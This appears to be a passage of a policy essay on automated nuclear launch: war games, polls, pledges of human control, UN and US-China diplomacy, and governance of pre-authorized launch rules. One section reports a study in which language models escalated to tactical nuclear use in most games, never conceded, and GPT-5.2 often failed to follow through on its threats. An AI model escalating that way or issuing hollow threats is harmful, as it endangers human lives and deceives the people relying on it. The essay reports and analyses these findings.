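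The results provide little evidence about rules meant to deter decapitation. Automation might add more credibility in that case, since the leaders couldn't retaliate themselves. But it might add very little if the attacker already expected surviving commanders to respond.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest" and note that many respondents didn't change their views. This is a reasonable reading of the results for the public. The evidence is weaker for politicians, whose decisions an automated threat would have to change.

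### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne's players were three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. In each game, the players led two fictional countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

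On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added accidents. When a model chose a nuclear option, even a warning, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the resulting action but wasn't told it was an accident.

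Nuclear threats usually did not make the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves, from warnings to strikes, for which he could observe the opponent's response, and the opponent reduced its aggression after 25 percent of them. For moves that involved at least a tactical nuclear strike, meaning one on a military target, he gives 18 percent in the main text and 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent, in an appendix. He also counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that," and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. Even when de-escalating, no model chose any of the eight options that were concessions of some kind at any point in the tournament.

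Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military moves, so these percentages don't show whether nuclear threats made de-escalation more or less likely. The figure for conditional threats also mainly reflects GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the 285. GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through, and its opponents came to discount its statements.

The rules of the game also discouraged backing down. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that stepped down in response to a nuclear threat would therefore usually lose territory immediately. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate." The models also had no family or city to lose in a nuclear war, as a president would.

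With those incentives, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into an attack on cities. These two cases are the closest the games come to an unreliable automated launch, because the system carried out a more extreme attack than the leader had chosen. The opponent could not know it was a mistake.

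Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, each side considered the other highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear options by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. This would be a serious problem for a country that automated its threats to make them more credible, but it was only one game. When GPT-5.2 played itself, each side also considered the other highly credible, yet the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond a nuclear warning. The outcome seems to have depended more on what each side expected the other to do than on how credible it considered the other.

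Deadlines had a much clearer effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other models. It used them every time when there was a deadline, and won 75 percent of those matches. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two causes. The finding still matters to anyone who wants a model to advise on a launch, because a model that seems cautious in unhurried tests could behave very differently in the few minutes a real nuclear warning allows.

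None of this shows how often human governments would give in. Payne suggests the models may lack the fear that restrained leaders during the Cuban missile crisis, though he adds that nuclear weapons have existed for only 80 years and the world may have been lucky. He also cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models' behavior may also depend on language. Payne ran all his games in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the cultural associations of other languages could make models more restrained.

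War games with people are a better guide to human decisions, and one series is directly relevant to threshold rules. As Schwartz and Horowitz recount, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) gathered military officers, officials and academics and gave some groups a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system. Many of those groups used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. So many players were willing to attack the systems whose failure might trigger a rule like North Korea's. The games did not test whether knowing about such a rule would have deterred them.

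### What experts and the public think of automation

Opinion surveys instead measure whether people would accept automated launch. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey by Onderco and Zutt (2021) of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority of whom thought that new technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. The experts' view is closer to the voters' view of accidents than to the MPs'.

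Recent polls have mostly covered lethal force in general. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Britain and France. They asked about six military uses of AI, from decision support to weapons that kill without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

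American polls point the same way. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79 percent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with equal support among Democrats and Republicans. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned, 57 percent of 2,200 adults opposed ever allowing AI weapons to decide on their own to kill, while 29 percent supported it. People who object to a drone choosing its own targets would presumably object even more to a computer launching nuclear missiles, but these questions didn't cover that.

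In a 2025 UMass Amherst survey, 44 percent of American respondents wanted nuclear use to require approval from another authority besides the president.

This opposition may weaken if a rival automates first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed when Gallup asked people to suppose that another country was building them. Jungherr and colleagues similarly found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind. A government that announced an automated launch system might therefore frighten voters in other countries into wanting one of their own.

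## Pledges and laws that limit automation

The United States, Britain, France and China have promised that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons, which is roughly what most people in those polls wanted. The US Congress has put a similar principle into law. But no treaty forbids a government from letting a machine launch its missiles, and Russia appears never to have made such a promise. The existing promises would still allow nearly every threshold rule on record.

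### What the four governments promised

Few American officials cared much about their country's pledge on AI and nuclear decisions when they adopted it in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in mid-2021, recalls suggesting that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department staff found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would do it. He thinks the pledge got into the review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry."

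The review commits the United States to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and ..." the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The promise covers both the warnings and advice that reach the president ("informing") and the launch itself ("executing"), but the sentence doesn't specify which actions are "critical". McGuire says the aim was never to keep AI out of nuclear command, and he expects AI to help greatly with early warning.

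Britain, France and the United States made almost the same promise in a 2022 paper for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper refers to "sovereign decisions" instead of the president's decisions. Shanahan points out that it doesn't mention AI. This makes the promise broader in one respect, because it also applies to simple if-then programs that could run an automated launch without AI.

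Britain also made its own promise in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. Unlike the other pledges, this one specifies which humans must be in control, by using the word "political". The promise is hard to reconcile with one of the reported options in the prime minister's letters, which lets a submarine commander use his own judgment.

China's promise is narrower, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Pranay Vaddi, then the senior White House official for arms control, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for a couple of years to get this statement. He counts it as a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts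 of the meeting, but he wouldn't call the statement an agreement.

Diplomats have also failed to get the principle into other documents. Shanahan notes that the State Department's first draft of a declaration on responsible military AI included the promise about nuclear weapons, but the published version doesn't mention them.

### What Congress has done

Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023. It would have barred the government from spending money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control." Officials who ignored the ban would have broken the law. But that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill.

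Lawmakers did pass a weaker provision, section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025. It states a policy that AI should not compromise certain nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The section doesn't cut off funding or punish anyone, so AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) overstates its force by listing it among laws and agreements "prohibiting" fully autonomous nuclear decisions. A new president can replace the posture review, but only Congress can repeal the section.

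The section also assumes that the president has made a decision that must be carried out. It does not cover what should happen if the president is dead, which is the situation most threshold rules are meant for.

### The UN vote

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is the broadest text on the subject. In it, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." Such resolutions do not bind governments.

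No nuclear-armed state voted for the UN resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations record. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

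The vote doesn't reliably show which governments accept human control, because Britain and France opposed a resolution that takes note of their own pledge. They may have objected to its scope, since it is easier to promise that a human will decide on a launch than to promise human oversight of every radar, computer and radio link involved. The American delegation did explain its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier.

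Even so, RSIS regards the nuclear resolution as a useful platform for further talks, and the Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more cautious, citing rivalry between states and their uneven commitments.

### Russia and the other nuclear states

Russia's published doctrine leaves nuclear use to the president, which is not the same as a pledge never to automate a launch. Its diplomats have avoided the subject or opposed new rules. In November 2026 a UN committee adopted Russia's resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The newspaper Kommersant reported that the text excluded military uses. That month American and Russian opposition weakened the outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons. Participants agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to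 CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Russia's silence isn't good evidence that it has automated nuclear launch. If Perimeter works as most Soviet witnesses described, with an officer making the final decision, Russia could make the statement that Biden and Xi agreed on without changing the system. It may be silent because it wants to keep the option of using the automatic mode that General Khalin described, or because it sees no reason to give the United States a promise without getting something in return.

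North Korea has moved furthest away from limiting automation, with a law that commits it to an automatic strike. India's doctrine already requires a political body to authorize nuclear use. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it would find it hard to publish a policy on who controls them.

### Diplomacy in 2026

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not settle what human control means at their review conference in the spring of 2026. In July a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued a non-binding appeal from Rome, asking governments to act immediately, with help from AI developers, to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. In September Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that there were still no agreed definitions or ways to hold governments to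 account. He added that the nuclear states recognized by the treaty had not held sustained discussions on how to apply the principle of human control.

He hoped that President Trump and Xi would open such talks at their Washington summit later that month. At the summit, Xi called for AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred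 name for AI.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

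The understanding between Trump and Xi goes further than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war. But it is vaguer, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for instance by only watching a screen. The wording comes from a finance minister's television interview, not a joint text. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

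### Four cases

The table applies three of the texts to four ways of launching nuclear weapons.

| Case | American pledge (2022) | Biden–Xi statement (2024) | UN resolution (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine launches once its trigger is met | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Machines test the conditions, then pass authority to an officer who may decline | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed |
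| A commander uses authority the president delegated in advance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The president decides on the basis of an AI-generated warning | Allowed if a human takes part in producing or checking the warning | Allowed | Allowed if humans oversee the warning system |

A government could defend even an automated launch under the Biden–Xi statement, which requires human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't specify when a human must make that decision. Suppose a leader switches on a fully automatic system during a crisis and dies in an attack an hour later, and the system then launches. The government's lawyers could argue that the leader had already decided to use nuclear weapons if certain conditions arose. The American wording rules out this argument because it also requires a human in the loop when the decision is carried out.

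Most witnesses describe Perimeter as a *handover to an officer*. A human makes the final choice, which satisfies the Biden–Xi statement. But machines alone judge whether an attack has occurred and whether the leaders are out of contact. Those judgments inform the launch, so a strict reading of the American wording would require a person to check them too. However, the American pledge concerns decisions by the president, who may never have made one in this case.

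Predelegation keeps humans involved throughout, so none of the three texts limits it. Eisenhower's instructions would comply with all three, even though they let a commander overseas use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack. An order giving forty colonels the same power would also comply. The texts were a response to worries about machines, and they don't address the danger that the wrong person will launch.

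The *AI-generated warning* is the case most likely to arise. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, helping to interpret vast streams of data, though that mission covers more than missile warning. Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that the Pentagon was giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning and intelligence.

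AI used elsewhere in the military can still affect a nuclear decision. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, warns that leaders may not know that AI has influenced the intelligence they receive. He recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which none of the pledges requires.

How much protection a human in the loop adds depends on what that person can check. In the earlier two-sensor example, a shared fault would cause a false launch about once in 270 years if nobody could intervene. A person who has independent information and rejects nine false alarms in ten would lengthen that interval to 2,700 years, but one who rejects only one in ten because of automation bias would lengthen it to just 300 years.

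Governments also use the same terms to mean different things. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. For some, "human control" may mean that a person must approve each step; for others, it may mean that a person supervises and can step in. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly refers to software and technical applications, while the American definition includes the wider infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making. Two governments could therefore both accept the UN text but disagree about which equipment it covers.

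### After the first explosion

McGuire told ChinaTalk that, as he reads the American pledge, a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that once they start flying, "all bets are off." He is sure leaders would then delegate decisions, and thinks AI might make some of them, possibly including decisions to launch.

The 2022 text contains no such exception. It begins with "in all cases" and covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. But if officials share McGuire's view, the pledge would stop applying just when a rule for retaliation takes effect. McGuire's exception would therefore cover a fully automatic Perimeter, provided the enemy had fired first and the sensors had detected the attack correctly.

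Vaddi also suggests that, in the distant future, a president might approve one general plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and strike targets without further approval. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now. McGuire would be comfortable with a firm ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because he thinks their military advantage might be marginal.

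### Are the pledges worth having?

Skeptics think the promises were easy to make because nobody wanted to do what they rule out. The AI Frontiers article argues that political leaders trust their own judgment too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, which would mean that Biden and Xi gave up nothing. It says autocrats are likely to be even less willing than elected leaders, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's leader, may order a nuclear launch. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved AI for nuclear decisions.

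Published requests are unlikely to include a country's most secret projects, so the Chinese evidence is suggestive at best. The argument that leaders won't hand over the launch decision is persuasive for a leader who expects to be alive and in contact. But a threshold rule is mainly for a leader who expects to be dead, and Eisenhower did hand over the decision for that case, though to commanders rather than a machine. The Soviet high command's rejection of automatic designs supports the skeptics, although Belyakov's 1985 memo shows that the idea had at least one serious backer.

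The United States needed about two years to get China to join the pledge, which is also odd if China gave up nothing by joining. Skeptics can fairly answer that China rarely agrees to say anything about its nuclear policy, so its reluctance may have had little to do with automation.

Scharre and Depp, who argued for such a commitment in 2024, call China's statement a "valuable first step" with much work still to do. The case for pledges is stronger if governments become more tempted to automate, for example because submarines become easier to find or warning times shrink. A government that had promised human control would then have to break that promise, openly or secretly, to automate a launch. By Fearon's logic, voters or allies might punish a leader for breaking it openly, though Xi does not answer to voters.

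A pledge can also restrain officials inside the government that made it. An American officer who proposed something like Kahn's doomsday machine today would have to explain why it didn't violate stated policy. McGuire's story suggests that such commitments are easiest to get before anyone has a program or a budget to defend.

A leader who has promised that a human will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons can't easily persuade an adversary that a computer will launch them on its own. This may be the pledges' most useful effect, since it makes automated threats over conventional disputes harder to believe. It also explains why a government that fears a strike that kills its leaders might refuse to make such a pledge.

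On balance, the pledges are worth having because states give up so little by making them. They make the most extreme arrangement somewhat harder to adopt, but they do little to limit predelegation or AI-generated warnings, which are much more likely.

### Could anyone check?

Verifying a ban on automated launch would be much harder than counting missiles. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines in port, but a command post where an officer controls the launch looks the same from above as one where the officer only watches. Tracking a test launch, such as the 1984 test of the Soviet Perimeter system, doesn't reveal whether an officer controlled it either.

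Inspectors inside the bunker would do only a little better. They could confirm that the launch circuit ran through a switch that a person had to turn, but a second circuit might bypass it. Suppose an adversary puts the chance that a state has a hidden automatic mode at 30 percent, and an inspection would detect such a mode, if it existed, one time in five. An inspection that found nothing would lower the estimate only to about 26 percent. States would resist more revealing inspections for the same reason they would not share source code. Vaddi says how each country is integrating AI into its military is a well-kept secret.

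A government that automates its launch to threaten others has to tell them, which would openly break the pledge. Cheating is easier for a government that wants the system only as insurance, because it can keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. A defector might expose such a system, but other governments cannot rely on that happening.

Several proposals would make the promises easier to judge, though they would not prove compliance. Kimball wants a formal commitment by the main nuclear states, regular reports on how their militaries use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states start by telling one another which features of AI systems they find most destabilizing. An adversary could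 compare such statements with its own intelligence over time. If a state refused to describe its arrangements even in outline, others would have a reason to examine them more closely.

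## Who controls a launch once the rule is written, and how rule-making could be governed

Pledges of human control mostly concern the moment of launch. But a threshold rule settles much of the decision long before then, when someone writes it, and none of the pledges specifies who may write it. *When Decapitation No Longer Matters* (Wu, 2026) builds a theory of deterrence on this point. If the theory is right, the people who draft, approve and review the rule matter more than the officer in the bunker.

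Wu published the paper in January 2026 on the website of EPINOVA, the company where Wu works. Wu calls its theoretical argument "structural rather than empirical" and does not test it against any historical case. Wu cites a 2024 article by Scharre and Depp as support, although they were arguing that governments should commit to human control.

### The argument

Wu begins by arguing that a first strike helps an attacker only if it makes retaliation less likely, smaller or less certain. On Wu's account, bombing missile bases, power stations or radio links does this only by affecting somebody who has yet to decide whether to retaliate, so a first strike depends on a human "bottleneck" that the attacker can disrupt.

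If a government has authorized retaliation in advance and surviving forces can carry it out without further approval, an attacker gains nothing by killing the leaders. Wu calls this condition "decapitation irrelevance". Officers with standing orders could produce it as well as machines could. In Wu's theory, AI is only a more robust way to carry out a decision that people have already made.

Wu concludes from this that political choice moves to the drafting of the rule. Designers know they can't easily stop a launch once it starts, so they will choose narrow triggers and leave out ambiguous events. The human in the loop becomes a "political technology" that gives the public somebody to hold responsible and makes the launch look like a choice, but seldom changes what happens.

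### What a first strike could still achieve

The claim about leaders is the soundest part of the theory. If retaliation is just as likely with the leaders dead, an attacker has no military reason to kill them. This holds only if the attacker believes in the rule, but the American and Soviet governments both hid theirs.

But Wu's further claim that first strikes in general become pointless doesn't follow, because an attacker who can't prevent retaliation may still be able to reduce it. Suppose a country expects to lose 90 if its enemy strikes first with everything it has. If the country strikes first, it destroys most of the enemy's missiles and loses 30 to the rest. A government that is sure war is coming therefore does better by striking first, even though retaliation is certain and killing the enemy's leaders would make no difference.

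Wu considers a related objection, that an attacker could destroy the forces and equipment that carry out the retaliation, and replies that no attacker could be confident of having destroyed all of them. This reply works well against an attacker who hopes to escape unharmed, but not against one who only wants to suffer less. Missile submarines would be a better answer, because they make even partial disarmament difficult, with or without a threshold rule.

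### Whether drafters choose narrow triggers

The historical record partly supports Wu. Eisenhower removed the example of a submarine in an American harbor, and the Soviet high command rejected the automatic versions of Perimeter. But Eisenhower also let commanders answer a conventional assault with nuclear weapons, and North Korea's law requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger". Lowther and McGiffin proposed a system that would launch before anything had exploded.

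Fear of decapitation can push drafters toward a broad trigger. Suppose a narrow trigger works after 70 percent of real attacks and causes a false launch once in 10,000 years, while a broad one works after 95 percent and causes a false launch once in 500 years. If the government thinks a missed attack is as bad as a false launch, it should choose the broad trigger once it puts the chance of a decapitation strike above about 1 in 130 a year. A frightened government could easily believe the risk was that high, whether or not it was.

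The people who draft launch rules also have worries that have little to do with the danger of a false launch. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, studied India, Pakistan and apartheid South Africa, partly through interviews with officials. He argues that a state's decision to hand over the ability to launch depends on whether it faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, how serious the domestic threats to the regime are, and how independent its military is.

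Wu's best defense is that governments have an incentive to be cautious even where other incentives outweigh it. A government with secure submarines can risk acting on that incentive. Governments without them are the least likely to be cautious and the most tempted to write a threshold rule.

### Gaps in the rule and the people who fill them

No threshold rule covers every case. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that power over the gaps belongs to whoever has the right to decide them. Eisenhower's instructions, for example, treated most of the Communist world as one enemy. By 1968 the Soviet Union and China were bitter rivals, and in 1969 their troops fought on the border. A commander applying the old orders would have had to attack both anyway or decide for himself that the orders were out of date.

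Wu could reply that drafters can provide for surprises by telling commanders not to launch in any case the rule doesn't cover. This is a sensible default, and it does return the choice to the drafters. But somebody still has to recognize that the case is new. The old orders did appear to cover an attack by the Soviet Union alone, even though they covered it badly.

The people who build sensors and interpret their signals also help decide when a trigger is met. If a rule refers to "a nuclear explosion" and an engineer sets the software to count any blast above one kiloton, the engineer has written part of the rule. Lowering the threshold to half a kiloton, so that the system misses fewer small weapons, would change the conditions for launch without a minister's approval.

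Intelligence analysts can have the same influence. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report from September that, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes were already in the air when somebody found the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers, but AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. An analyst like this would have no launch authority, but could still supply the finding that transfers it to somebody else.

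Wu could answer that sensor settings and analytical methods are part of the design, so whoever governs the design should govern them too. That is right in principle, but it makes governing the design a much larger job than approving a page of text. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, points out that commercial firms drive most of the progress in AI. Their engineers generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI, so neither group is well placed to notice when a software update has changed the conditions that trigger a launch.

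### Is the officer's veto only symbolic?

Wu argues that people under extreme pressure mostly follow their protocols, so when they seem to be exercising judgment, they are usually carrying out a choice made earlier. Several people have done otherwise. Petrov reported a malfunction in 1983, and most Soviet missile divisions recognized that a preliminary command was a mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down after consulting two other officers, one of them Vasily Arkhipov. Other veterans of the mission have doubted his account.

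The time available also varies more than Wu allows. Shanahan notes that leaders might have only minutes in a launch-on-warning case, but days or weeks in others. A rule that takes effect only after explosions and then an hour of silence gives an officer time to think, but little information.

These cases don't refute Wu entirely, because none of these people faced a rule requiring them to launch, a trigger that appeared to have been met and a government that appeared to be gone, all at the same time. Conditions may also get worse for future officers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation observes that Petrov had time to doubt a single alarm, whereas an officer working with a modern AI system might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

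The officer's veto is best seen as an unreliable safeguard, which is still more valuable than a symbolic one. Wu objects that the possibility of a last-minute refusal tempts adversaries to test a country's resolve. But even a fairly small chance of retaliation can deter an attack, so deterrence usually still works when an officer might refuse.

### Responsibility for a pre-authorized launch

Wu accepts that if the drafters make the important choice, they should bear much of the responsibility for it. The law only partly reflects this view. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, explains that a state is responsible for what its agents do, even when they exceed their orders. A commander may be guilty of a crime for ordering an unlawful attack or for failing to prevent one. Subordinates must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and can't excuse themselves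 by saying that a superior gave it.

A threshold rule is hard to reconcile with each of these principles. The leader who signed it may be dead or have left office ten years ago. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, but the drafters can't know whether refugees will be camping beside the target at the time of launch. The officer who receives authority might know no more than the drafters did. Automating the launch removes the last person who could have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order.

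Responsibility is also unclear when a leader inherits the rule. The leader didn't write it and may not have read it, but could have cancelled it on any day in office. Requiring each new leader to sign the rule would at least show who had adopted it. As Wu says, blaming someone after a nuclear war changes nothing, so responsibility is useful mainly if it makes people more careful beforehand.

### Who should draft it

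A *leader acting alone* can write a rule quickly and keep it secret, as British prime ministers do with their letters to submarine commanders, but nobody else can then catch a mistake. A *cabinet* brings in ministers who worry about allies, law and the economy, but they may not know what the sensors can detect, and they also have to keep the rule secret.

The *military* understands the equipment best and usually has to do much of the drafting. It also has reasons to prefer instructions that work quickly and leave commanders free to act. Its planning can also go beyond what political leaders have approved. In 1968 American commanders prepared a plan, Fracture Jaw, to use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. War on the Rocks describes how officials in the Pentagon and the White House let the preparations proceed without President Johnson's full knowledge. He shut the planning down when he found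 out.

A *legislature* can give a rule more legitimacy than any of the others, provided its members are free to vote against it, which North Korea's are not. But legislatures are slow and mostly work in public, so they are poorly suited to deciding details such as how many explosions a rule should require. They are better suited to setting limits, such as forbidding any delegate to use nuclear weapons first. The military could then draft a rule within those limits for the cabinet to approve. This would be slower than letting the leader decide alone, but a rule written in peacetime is rarely urgent.

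### Checks and what they cost

Governments could add several checks to any of these arrangements.

| Check | What it could catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Targets or responses that the law forbids | Lawyers who work for the leader may approve whatever the leader wants |
| Second approver for the rule | A reckless or careless author | Another person knows the secret, and the two may disagree |
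| Separate activation | Equipment faults in peacetime | A surprise attack may come before anyone switches the rule on |
| Expiry date | A rule that has outlived its purpose | The rule may lapse just before the country needs it |
| Review by each new leader | Assumptions that earlier leaders never questioned | A busy newcomer may sign without reading |
| Secret briefing of legislators | Neglect of the other checks | Leaks become more likely, and legislators can't tell voters what they learn |
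| Independent testing | Faults in sensors, software and wiring | The testers learn how to defeat the system |

Legal review might have caught the worst feature of the old American orders, which sent missiles to China even if only the Soviet Union had attacked. Crawford wants legal advisers at every stage that leads to a launch, and her draft code would require countries at war to respect the neutrality of those outside it. A lawyer applying that principle would have questioned the strikes on China. Burr recounts that General David Shoup of the Marine Corps had already called the same feature of the first unified American war plan "unfair". After a decapitation strike there would probably be no lawyer to consult, so this review has to happen when officials draft the rule and whenever they change the targets.

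The US government already briefs legislators on part of this. Chapter 24 of the federal law on the armed forces requires the defense secretary to brief the defense committees by March 15 each year on the country's strategy, plans and options for using nuclear weapons. Until 2031, the president must also report to Congress at least 60 days before carrying out certain changes to them. A reasonable reading of these requirements would cover any instructions for commanders who have lost contact with the president. An administration that wanted to hide such instructions might read the law more narrowly, and Congress would have trouble objecting if it didn't know they existed.

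### Limits on sole authority

In December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that "from the point of view of logic there was no reason" why the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he added that history had given him this power. Several proposals would take away part of that power from the president.

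Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would bar a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and authorized the strike. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed that, before any first use, the defense secretary should certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general should certify that it was legal. Crawford would require at least two authorized people to agree to every launch, in attack or defense.

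A limit on first use would affect threshold rules even though it wouldn't restrict retaliation. A president who couldn't order a first strike without Congress presumably couldn't delegate one to a general either, which would rule out part of Eisenhower's instructions. Opponents argue that such a law would infringe the president's constitutional powers as commander in chief and worry allies who count on American nuclear protection.

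Requiring two people to approve retaliation makes it more likely that an attack on Washington would leave no one able to order it. Suppose the president and the defense secretary each have an even chance of surviving such an attack, independently of each other. The chance that retaliation can be ordered is 50 percent if the president alone can order it, but 25 percent if both must agree. A government that required both would have a stronger reason to delegate authority in advance, which could leave a general, rather than the president, able to order a launch alone.

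If a second person had to approve the rule instead of the launch, retaliation under an approved rule would be as fast as before. The approval would take place when nobody is under attack, so a week's argument would do no harm. A president who drafted a reckless rule would need a colleague's signature to put it into force. This would not stop a president from giving a reckless order in person, which is what most proposals to limit sole authority are meant to prevent.

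### Fail-safe reviews

The closest existing model for independent testing is the nuclear fail-safe review, a broad examination of how nuclear weapons might go off by accident, by mistake or without permission. The first American review began in the early 1990s. According to NTI, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to chair it, with strong support from Senator Sam Nunn, who later co-founded NTI.

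NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how the committee tried to stay independent by hearing from authorities outside government, considering dissenting views and using red teams, which look for weaknesses as an enemy would. The committee examined whether the command system could both prevent unauthorized use and carry out a genuine order in time. It also considered devices to destroy missiles after launch, which would allow an override later than is now possible. However, an enemy who stole the destruct codes could stop a real retaliation. Little information is public about what the committee recommended.

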